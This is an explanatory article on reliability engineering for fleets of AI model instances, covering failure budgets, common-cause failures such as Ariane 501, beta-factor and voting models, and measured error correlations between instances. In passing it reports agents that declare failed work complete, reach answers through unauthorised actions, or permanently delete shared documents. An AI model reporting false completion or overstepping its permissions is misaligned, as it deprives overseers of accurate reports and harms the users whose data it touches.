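# Reliability engineering for fleets of AI instances that share one model

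## Fleets of AI instances and failure budgets

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and how to make them fail less. Engineers developed it for aircraft, nuclear reactors, railway signals and chemical plants. Its main tools are inspection, maintenance, backups that take over from broken parts, and numerical targets for how much failure is acceptable. Operators of AI systems now face the same kind of problem. A company that uses an AI model to answer customers, move money or change software may run hundreds or thousands of copies at once, each on its own task. Each running copy is an *instance* of the model, and all the instances an operator runs for one purpose form a *fleet*.

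An AI instance's failures come from its design, which every instance of the model shares, from its input, which is partly shared, and from chance, which differs between instances. Lorries of one make also share a design, but they mostly break down one at a time, through wear, which does not affect AI instances.

### What instances share and what differs

Every instance of a model has the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so all instances share any gaps and bad habits left by training. Operators usually also give them the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every task) and run them on the same version of the serving software, often with the same tools and document store. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it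 as current to a technician, who accepts it, although no single component appears to have broken. In a fleet that shares one document store, every instance given that repair would retrieve the same out-of-date procedure.

Instances that share a model still differ in their context (the text in front of them), task and memory, and sometimes in their tools and permissions. They may also run on different hardware. Their output varies by chance too, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Runs still differ at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely fragment. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to the computation itself. For instance, rounding makes a sum depend on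 the order of addition, and the number of requests a server handles together can change the result. One different fragment early on can change the rest of the work.

### Failures per task and failures per year

A *failure* is an output or action that breaks the stated requirement for the task. The requirement has to cover conduct as well as results, so an agent (a model that acts through tools) fails if it reaches the right answer through an unauthorised action. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the matter to a person.

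The *failure probability per task* is the chance that one instance fails on one task drawn from actual use. Some researchers disagree about whether AI agents have such a number. Classical reliability engineering assumes a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents have either, since an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Pan and colleagues are more willing to apply the classical methods, provided that the operator states the failure definition, operating conditions and evidence together, and renews the evidence when the model, prompt or tools change. Rabanser and colleagues' doubt seems right for a general-purpose assistant. A failure probability is easier to estimate for a fleet with one job, such as handling refunds for one airline, because the operator can sample last month's tasks and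 count the failures. The operator must also count the tasks sampled, since a rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone.

A *failure budget* is the number of failures of a given severity that the operator accepts per year across the whole fleet, not counting those that a person or a checking program stops in time. Severity matters because agents with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. An operator might budget for thousands of misnamed folders a year but no more than one deletion.

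Take a fleet of 1,000 instances, each of which does 100 consequential tasks a day. The figures are illustrative and describe no actual operator.

- The fleet does 1,000 × 100 × 365 = 36.5 million tasks a year.
- At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per task, it fails 3,650 times a year, or ten times a day.
- A budget of one uncaught failure a year allows 1 in 36.5 million, or about 2.7 in 100 million per task.

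The operator therefore has to reduce uncaught failures by a factor of 3,650, by making instances fail less often, catching their failures, or both. One failure in a hundred days of work looks excellent for a single instance, but at that rate a fleet of this size has a failure within hours.

A budget of one failure a year across 1,000 instances is strict, but aviation has a stricter one. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If the instances work around the clock, their budget allows about 1.1 failures per ten million instance-hours, roughly a hundred times the aviation limit.

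Two properties of the budget are easy to miss. It is an average, so even a fleet that meets it exactly will have bad years: if failures strike independently, a fleet that averages one a year has none in 37% of years and two or more in 26%. It is also very hard to demonstrate by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 2.7 in 100 million, a tester needs about 109 million tasks in a row without a failure, which is three years of the whole fleet's work. (Whether an operator must produce such evidence once for the model or again for each instance is a matter of dispute.)

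The yearly average also doesn't show whether failures cluster. A fleet with 3,650 failures a year might have ten every day, scattered over unrelated tasks, and a small team could fix them. It might instead have almost none until a supplier changes a form and all 1,000 instances misread it three or four times each in an afternoon. The expected number per year is the same, because expected numbers add up whether or not the failures are connected. An operator who could handle ten failures a day might not survive thousands in an afternoon, so a sensible budget limits the size of a single event as well as the yearly total.

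### Redundancy and the loss of Ariane 501

Engineers usually deal with an unreliable part through *redundancy*, the use of more units than the task needs, so that some can fail without harm. Gorbunova's *Why Generative AI Fails* applies this idea to AI by having several models check one another, on the reasoning that when one component fails, others still work. That holds when the components fail for separate reasons. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several units fail, and the backup can fail along with the main unit, as happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996.

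The rocket had two inertial reference systems, units that measure its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and identical software. One was active and the other ran beside it on standby, and the on-board computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what went wrong about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence:

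1. Both units were still running an alignment routine that serves no purpose after lift-off. The designers had kept it from Ariane 4, the previous rocket.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a value that depends on that speed grew far beyond what the designers expected.
3. The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which was too small to hold it. Nothing protected the conversion, and an error resulted.
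4. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit did so first.
5. One data cycle later, a matter of 72 milliseconds, the active unit did the same for the same reason, and the computer had nothing to switch to.
6. The computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

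The designers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values had physical limits or a wide margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80%. Nobody checked that belief against the trajectory of Ariane 5 or tested the units on that trajectory. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

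The order to shut down makes sense if the error comes from a random hardware fault, because then the other unit is probably healthy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, and that in this case the rule switched off two units that were still healthy. The second unit gave no protection against a fault in the software that both units shared. The Board recommended that engineers assume critical software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it to be correct.

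AI instances differ from the guidance units in two ways, one that makes a backup more useful and one that makes it less useful. The guidance units ran the same fixed program on nearly the same input, whereas two AI instances with the same task can take different paths, so a second instance will sometimes succeed where the first failed. How much it adds depends on the share of failures that have a common cause. The guidance units also declared their failure, which AI agents often don't do, and a backup is of little use unless something detects that it is needed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a study of ten models in one agent program in which three quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete.

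### How reliable single agents are

Most tests of AI agents report only the share of tasks the agent gets right. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve more measures in four groups. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Actions, by type | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
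| | Actions, by order | Whether runs take them in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the instruction has other wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
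| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed |
| | Brier score | Closeness of confidence to outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur |

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that need web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random with 20% probability.

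Their main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public scoreboard, also shows that the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The overall score is limited evidence for this finding because it averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness has little room to rise. Most models already score near the top on it, except in their sensitivity to wording. Calibration, however, has clearly improved. The finding is best supported for consistency, where smaller models often equal or beat larger ones.

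Consistency is also the measure that needs the most careful interpretation for a fleet. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five of its runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. The least accurate agent on the Princeton scoreboard gets 16.7% of tasks right but scores 0.80 for consistency, because it tends to fail the same tasks every time. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about its own consistency score, which an agent can maximize by failing every task in the same way. Consistency is useful to someone running one agent, since fixed weak spots are easier to find and guard against. In a fleet, however, it makes a second instance less likely to succeed where the first failed,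 because the instances fail on the same tasks.

Later tests cover newer models. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave each model eight attempts at every auditing task. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests software work done through a computer's screen, and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, gave each model three attempts at every task.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Right every time | Right at least once |
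|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 44% | 87% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 13% | 76% |
| *CUA-SWE*, game tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| *DMAIC-Bench*, one class of 48 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 35.4% | 41.7% |
| *DMAIC-Bench*, one class of 48 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 31.2% | 39.6% |

There has been progress since the Princeton study. On the *CUA-SWE* game tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was right every time on 3.4% of tasks, a tenth of Astra's share, though the set is small and the difference is nine tasks. Models are still inconsistent on hard tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading models five times each on 100 programming tasks, and on 80 of them no model earned full marks in all five runs.

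None of these percentages estimates the failure probability of a working fleet, because test designers look for difficult tasks and much of a fleet's work is routine. Vrdoljak and colleagues, for example, selected tasks that were difficult for current models. The example's figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore remains an assumption. The distribution of failures across tasks is more informative than their number. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the auditing tasks on a single attempt. If it had the same 69% chance on every task and every attempt were independent, it would fail all eight attempts on about one task in 12,000. It failed all eight on 13% of them. Some of those tasks may be faulty, as 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench were, but a great many would have to be faulty to explain a gap that large.

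## How a shared cause of failure limits redundancy

Suppose the operator of the 1,000-instance fleet gives every task to two instances and releases the result only if they agree. If they disagree, the task stops and a person takes over. The operator now needs 2,000 instances to complete the same 36.5 million tasks a year. If each instance fails on 1 task in 10,000 and the two fail independently, both fail on 1 task in 100 million, or about 0.4 tasks a year, which is within the budget of one.

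Instances that share a model don't fail independently, so the probability that they all fail together is higher than it would be if they did. How much higher depends on the form of the dependence. Two standard descriptions of the dependence can imply exactly the same benefit from adding a second instance, but benefits that differ a thousandfold from adding a fifth.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers devised the beta-factor model for backup equipment, and it now appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It splits each unit's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β, the *shared fraction*, comes from causes that defeat all the units at once. The rest, (1 − β)p, comes from causes that strike each unit separately. Two units fail together if a shared cause strikes, or if two separate causes happen to coincide:

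P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The formula slightly overcounts, because a separate cause makes no difference after a shared cause has already produced a failure. The error is negligible when failures are rare, as in the running example, where p is 1 in 10,000.

| Shared fraction β | Tasks a year on which both instances fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.02% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 37 |
| 10% | 365 |
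| 100% | 3,650 |

At β = 10%, the two instances fail together 365 times a year from shared causes and 0.3 times by coincidence. Adding the second instance has therefore cut failures by a factor of 10, whereas it would have cut them by a factor of 10,000 if failures were independent. Requiring a third instance to agree as well would remove most of the 0.3 coincidental failures but none of the 365 from shared causes. In this failure model, redundancy cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/β.

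To meet the budget of one failure a year, the operator needs β just below 0.02%, so at most one failure in about 5,700 can have a shared cause. Shared causes would then produce about 0.6 failures a year, and the operator would need many years of records to estimate β and tell whether it was low enough.

The operator also cannot use a value of β taken from hardware. Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures from a shared cause are often spread over time, and that this has helped reactor safety systems to cope with them. If damp is corroding four sensors, the first failure gives the engineers a chance to inspect the other three. Identical software can fail in every copy at once, as it did on Ariane 501.

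The table also counts every joint failure as uncaught, which is usually too pessimistic. If one instance gets the amount of a refund wrong and the other gets the customer wrong, their outputs differ and the comparison stops the task. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification for three AI models that read web pages about chemicals and list the official hazard codes. The models vote on each code separately. If one model omits the first code and another omits the second, each code still gets two votes and the final list is correct, but the paper's calculation counts this as a failure.

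However, the calculation overestimated reliability when a model was missing. The only wrong list in the 90 votes came after a server error removed one of the three models. The remaining two then had to agree on every code, so a code was lost if either model omitted it. An operator who analyses a fleet with all its instances present should also analyse it with some missing.

The comparison can fail too. Tunctürk and colleagues write the failure probability of the whole system as v + (1 − v)J, where v is the chance that the voting step fails and J is the chance that too many of the models fail together. The result can't fall below v, however many models vote. If the voting step failed on 5% of tasks, they estimate, the three-model system would at best be about as reliable as the second-best model alone. For the fleet, a comparison program that released wrong results of its own accord would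 have to do so on fewer than 2.7 tasks in 100 million. One that merely overlooked some disagreements would have far fewer chances to do harm, since the two instances disagree because of a failure only about 7,000 times a year. (Someone has to deal with those disagreements, about 20 a day, plus any cases in which two correct results look different.)

In the same study, raising the shared fraction from 0 to 100% increased the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.1% to 7.1%. That result doesn't carry over to a fleet. Tunctürk and colleagues apply the shared fraction to the failure probability of their best model, since a cause that makes all three models fail can't occur more often than the best one fails. Their best model never failed in the tests. A fleet of identical instances has no stronger member to limit the shared causes in this way.

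### The effective number of instances

When many instances vote on an answer, researchers more often describe the dependence by the *error correlation* ρ. It is 0 when one instance's failure makes another's no more likely, and 1 when the two always fail on the same tasks. From ρ one can calculate how many independent instances would give as steady a vote:

1. Score each of n instances 1 if it fails a task and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p).
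2. By the definition of correlation, any two scores have covariance ρp(1 − p).
3. The share of instances that fail is the sum of the scores divided by n. Its variance is therefore the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². This comes to p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
4. For m independent instances the variance would be p(1 − p)/m.
5. The two are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

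This m is the *effective number of instances*. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Instances | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same formula and concludes that at a correlation of 0.1 a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. He notes that this comparison describes how sharply the vote share concentrates. Using it to judge how often the committee is wrong can lead to badly mistaken conclusions.

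In the two-instance design, both instances fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), so ρ is almost equal to β when failures are rare. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the effective number of instances only from 2 to 1.8, but it raises the expected number of joint failures from 0.4 to 365 a year.

Voting has a similar problem. Suppose two AI models, A and B, answer yes-or-no questions. Each is less accurate on some questions than on others, and the operator takes the majority answer from several runs.

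| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that are hard | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |
| Chance of a wrong answer on a hard question | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of a wrong answer on any other | 0% | 5% |
| Wrong answers overall, one run | 10% | 10% |
| Error correlation between runs | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Highest possible effective number | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong majorities, three runs | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Wrong majorities, unlimited runs | 0% | 7.7% |

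Both models have the same average error and correlation, so they also have the same effective number. With enough runs, model A's majority is never wrong, because 60% of the runs are right even on its hard questions. Model B's majority is wrong on every hard question. The majority of three independent voters, each with a 10% error rate, would be wrong 2.8% of the time, which matches neither model. The majority's accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed over the questions, which the average error and the correlation don't fully describe.

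### Tasks of varying difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already doubted that a single correlation could capture shared failure. They worked on software for uses such as flight control, where one proposal was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the programs vote, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. They showed that the programs will tend to fail together even if the teams have no influence on one another.

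Their argument starts from the difficulty of each input. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that such teams might write which fail on input x. In a fleet, θ(x) is the chance that one run of the AI model fails on task x. Two runs that are independent on that task both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all the tasks in actual use, then:

- one run fails with probability p, the average of θ
- two runs both fail with the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ.

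The variance is zero only if every task is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two runs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though neither affects the other.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because tails on one coin makes the second condition more likely, and so makes tails on the other coin more likely too.

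The theory fits runs of an AI model rather well. An operator can estimate θ(x) directly by running the model on one task a hundred times, whereas the population of programs that teams might write is an abstraction. But the theory assumes that runs are independent once the task is given, so the "task" has to include everything they share. If two instances read the same out-of-date repair procedure, that procedure is part of what makes the task difficult. Instances that read each other's drafts don't satisfy the assumption at all. Eckhardt and Lee also assume a stable mix of inputs that arrive independently, so their model gives the expected number of failures but doesn't cover an afternoon when every customer sends the same misleading form.

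Modest differences in difficulty between inputs greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. Two programs then fail together on 6 inputs in a million, about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A vote among five programs reduces failures by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 under independence. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the 5 that would be enough if failures were independent.

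The beta-factor model is an extreme case of this one, in which every run fails on a few tasks and has the same chance of failure on all the others. For two instances per task, a less extreme distribution can give exactly the same result. Suppose that each run has a 10% chance of failure on one task in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. The average failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. The next table gives the number of tasks per year on which all the instances fail.

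| Instances that must agree | β = 10%: a few impossible tasks | Many slightly difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| 2 | 365 | 365 |
| 3 | 365 | 37 |
| 4 | 365 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 365 | 0.4 |

Under the second distribution, an operator can meet the budget with five instances per task. Under the first, no number of instances is enough, and the operator should spend the money on something else. Telling the two cases apart takes at least three runs per task, because in both cases a second run fails on a tenth of the tasks that the first run failed. On tasks that two runs have failed, a third run almost always fails in the first case and fails 10% of the time in the second.

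Real models seem to have some tasks of each kind. Claude Opus 5.5's failure on all eight attempts at 13% of the auditing tasks looks like the first. The hazard-code study by Tunctürk and colleagues contains a cleaner example, though a very small one. Its weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed 30 of 70 runs on substances with several codes. The 30 failures were ten runs out of ten on three substances, and it never failed on the other four. A failure probability of 43% describes none of the seven. (Larger measurements of how often runs fail together need a section to themselves.)

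### The floor under majority voting

The same reasoning gives the limit on how much a majority vote can help. On one task, the number of failures in n runs (n odd) follows a binomial distribution, and the majority is wrong if at least (n + 1)/2 runs fail. The vote's overall failure probability is the probability of a wrong majority on each task, averaged over all tasks.

As the number of runs n grows, the share that fail on task x approaches θ(x), the probability that a single run fails, by the law of large numbers. The majority vote is then almost always right on tasks where θ(x) is below one half and almost always wrong on tasks where it is above. The vote's overall failure probability therefore approaches the share of tasks on which a single run is more likely to fail than succeed, plus half the share on which the odds are even. Aksu calls this limit the voting floor.

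If a model is right 95% of the time on 98% of tasks and 30% of the time on the remaining 2%, one run errs on 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 70% = 6.3% of tasks. A majority vote over unlimited runs eliminates errors in the first group but gets every task in the second group wrong, so the error rate is still 2%.

| Runs that vote | Wrong majorities | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
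| 3 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.79% | 0.23% |
| 7 | 1.77% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 1.81% | 0.01% |
| No limit | 2.0% | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first three runs. After seven, the vote gets slightly worse, because a small group of runs is more likely than a large one to get a hard task right by luck. Eckhardt and Lee constructed an example in which seven versions also do best. They show that voting always helps on average if no task has a failure chance above one half. If some tasks do, voting can hurt. For example, if a model fails 60% of the time on some tasks and never on the others, every added pair of votes makes the result worse, even if the model's average failure probability is tiny.

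The error correlation in the example is 0.14, so the effective number of instances can't exceed about seven. A vote among seven independent instances would be wrong on 0.05% of tasks, which is one-fortieth of the floor.

For the 1,000-instance fleet to stay within its budget of one failure a year, tasks on which the model fails more often than it succeeds can make up no more than about one in 36.5 million. Confirming this by testing is as hard as confirming the budget itself.

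Correlation produces no floor if shared circumstances make the voters less accurate but never push them below one half. By Aksu's theorem, the vote then still converges on the right answer, but more slowly. Aksu also examines a common statistical model in which an instance errs when the sum of a shared disturbance and a private one passes a threshold. Both disturbances follow the bell curve, which has no upper limit, so any correlation above zero gives some floor, though it may be very low. If each instance is right 90% of the time, the floor is about 1 in 40,000 when the correlation between their disturbances is 0.1, and 3.5% when it is 0.5. These figures depend heavily on the bell curve's far tail, where there is rarely any data, and I expect few operators know whether that tail describes their model.

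The floor also assumes that a wrong majority agrees on one wrong answer. If the failed runs scatter among many possible answers, the right answer can win with 30% of the votes. But runs of similar models often don't scatter. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases where agents that share training and prompts converge on the same mistaken reasoning.

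Yang and colleagues replace majority voting with a separate model that finds the step at which the agents' reasoning diverges, compares the arguments on each side and picks the better one. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, this method recovered the right answer on 65% of questions in a set of school mathematics problems and 82% in a set of competition problems. These rates may not carry over to other work, because the study used small models and mathematical steps are unusually easy to check. The result does show that the error floor is specific to majority voting and that a better way of choosing can lower it. In the example above, at least one of the seven runs is right on 92% of the hard tasks.

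### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs from different populations, such as teams that must use different algorithms or programming languages. Each population has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The chance that one program from each population fails on the same input is the average of θA × θB over inputs, which equals the product of the two average failure probabilities plus the covariance of θA and θB.

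With a single method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which can't be negative, so a pair can do no better than if its failures were independent. With two methods, the covariance is negative if the tasks that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence.

Suppose the operator runs 100,000 tasks a day and pairs each instance with an instance of a second AI model. For each model, one task in 1,000 is hard. The model has a 10% chance of failing on each hard task and never fails on the others. If both models find the same tasks hard, they fail together 365 times a year, and the second model is no more useful than another instance of the first. If their hard tasks are unrelated, they fail together about 0.4 times a year. If no task is hard for both, they never fail together.

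A mixed pair fails together no more often than the two single-method pairs do on average. This is because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so the average of θA × θB can't exceed the mean of the averages of θA² and θB². A mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better single-method pair, so an operator with one excellent model may do worse by pairing it with a poor one than by running two copies of it.

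In the hazard-code study, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times, always on the same substance, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on three different ones. If their failures were independent, we would expect both models to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. As Tunctürk and colleagues say, this is weak evidence, because if one model's hard substance and the other's three were picked at random from the seven, there would be a four in seven chance of no overlap.

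Versions may also become more alike as developers improve them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends these models to programs that change through debugging, and examines the trade-off between more reliable versions and a possible loss of diversity. If developers debug two versions with the same tests, they fix the faults those tests expose, but both versions keep any faults the tests miss. Each version then fails less often, but a larger share of its remaining failures may coincide with the other's.

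## How often instances of one model fail together

With two instances per task, the 1,000-instance fleet can meet its budget only if at most one failure in about 5,700 has a shared cause. The rates measured so far are much higher. In one experiment with 6,000 tasks, the second of two instances failed on 92% of the tasks that the first had failed.

### An experiment with 18,000 tasks

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on short tasks from retail and finance. The retail tasks involved order totals, refund policies and limits on promotional discounts. The financial tasks involved transaction limits, watchlist checks and required disclaimers. An agent failed if it broke any of a task's hard rules. Ordinary code checked whether the agents followed the rules, because an AI judge might have blind spots that make unrelated failures look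 connected.

In the main experiment, the first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B and passed its output to the second agent. The researchers varied the second agent's model and ran 6,000 tasks with each choice.

| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent's model | Mistral Small 24B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 12B (Google) |
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
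| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Overlap: both failed, as a share of tasks that either failed | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The two Mistral Small instances failed together on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The error correlation ρ was 0.92, which makes the two instances equivalent to 1.04 independent ones.

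The handoff accounts for part of this, because the second agent worked from the first one's output. When Bhardwaj and colleagues put the much stronger Grok 4.5 in first place, Mistral Small's failure rate in second place fell from 37% to 6%. So they also tested two layouts in which the agents received the task separately and never saw each other's work. In one, three workers did each task and ordinary code combined their results. Two workers that both ran Mistral Small had an overlap of about 83%, which fell to about 62% when one ran Ministral instead and about 64% when it ran Gemma. The other layout, with two workers, gave similar reductions. Redundant instances normally receive a task separately, so 83% is a better guide for a fleet than 90%.

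The three-worker layout also provided a check, because the researchers changed the model of only one worker and ran Mistral Small on the other two throughout. If a shift in the mix of tasks or a fault at the provider had caused the differences between conditions, the unchanged pair's results should have shifted too. The pair's overlap stayed between 83% and 85%, and none of 15 comparisons between conditions found a significant change. The 15 comparisons apply five measures to the same data, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 separate checks. The check would also have missed a problem that affected only the changed worker.

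Putting a different model in the second position weakened the association between failures in all three layouts. Choosing that model from another vendor rather than the same one had no reliable further effect. The odds ratio was lower with Gemma than with Ministral in every layout, but the difference was statistically clear in only one. The experiment tested only one different model from the same vendor and one from another, so it provides little evidence about vendors in general.

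The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, one of whom is affiliated with the company that develops the software they evaluate. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, but kept the plan in their own repository rather than an outside registry. Mistral Small's failure rate of nearly four tasks in ten is a larger concern for a fleet operator. The tasks came from only six generators, so a model that failed almost everything from two of them would fail a third of all tasks, and its instances would agree on nearly every one. The settings may also have made the instances more alike. The temperature was only 0.2, and the limit of 160 tokens (fragments of text) per answer would cut off any instance that wrote a long one.

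### Why overlap can rank pairs wrongly

By the overlap figures, Mistral Small fails together with Ministral, another Mistral model, less often than with Google's Gemma. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to Ministral's weakness. Ministral failed 3,046 tasks, while Mistral Small failed only 2,355. Even if Ministral had failed every task that Mistral Small failed, the overlap would have been 2,355/3,046, or 77.3%. The measured 73.6% is close to that maximum. Gemma failed about as often as Mistral Small, so the maximum overlap for that pair was 97.2%, and the measured 79.4% is well below it.

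The odds ratio doesn't have this ceiling. It is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. For two instances of Mistral Small, this is (2,177 × 3,582)/(189 × 52), or about 793. The researchers get 784 because they add 0.5 to each count, which keeps the ratio finite if a count is zero. By this measure, failures are slightly less strongly associated in the Gemma pair than in the Ministral pair, but the difference could be due to chance.

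Bhardwaj and colleagues had planned to use a measure that also depends on the failure rates, but switched to the odds ratio after seeing the reversal. They disclose the switch and report all five measures. Whichever measure is used, two instances of one model are the most closely connected pair.

An operator who adds a second instance for safety mainly needs to know how many tasks both will fail, and neither overlap nor the odds ratio gives that number. Two instances of Mistral Small failed together on 2,177 tasks. The Ministral pair failed together on 2,289, even though its failures were less closely connected. The Gemma pair failed together on 1,987, 9% fewer than the two Mistral Small instances. Part of that reduction may be due to chance, because each condition used its own sample of tasks and the first agent failed 4% fewer in the Gemma condition.

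The Grok condition is an extreme example of the ceiling. Grok 4.5 failed 33 of 1,901 tasks, and Mistral Small, in second place, failed all 33 and another 80. The overlap is 29%, the highest possible with those failure rates. The pair's odds ratio is the highest in the paper, but Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing it with the others because it comes from so few failures and a very different failure rate.

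### Estimates for newer models

Mistral Small is far weaker than the best models now available. Tests that give a newer model the same task several times allow a rough estimate of its error correlation. Let D be the chance that two runs of a task disagree, with one success and one failure, and let p be the failure probability. Since both runs fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p):

D = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so ρ = 1 − D/(2p(1 − p))

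With three runs per task, mixed results always mean that two of the three pairs disagree, so D is two-thirds of the share of tasks with mixed results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was right every time on 35.4% of 48 data-analysis tasks and at least once on 41.7%. About 6% of the tasks had mixed results, so D is about 4%. The model's failure probability was between 60% and 63%, which gives a ρ of 0.91.

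| Test | Model | Tasks with mixed results | Error correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DMAIC-Bench*, one class of 48 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0.91 |
| *DMAIC-Bench*, one class of 48 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 0.88 |
| *CUA-SWE*, game tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 0.63 |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 0.43 to 0.75 |

The auditing test gives only a range, because eight runs with mixed results can contain from 7 to 16 disagreeing pairs out of 28. The other estimates come from 48 tasks or fewer, so they are imprecise. Faulty test tasks would raise the correlation, since every run fails them.

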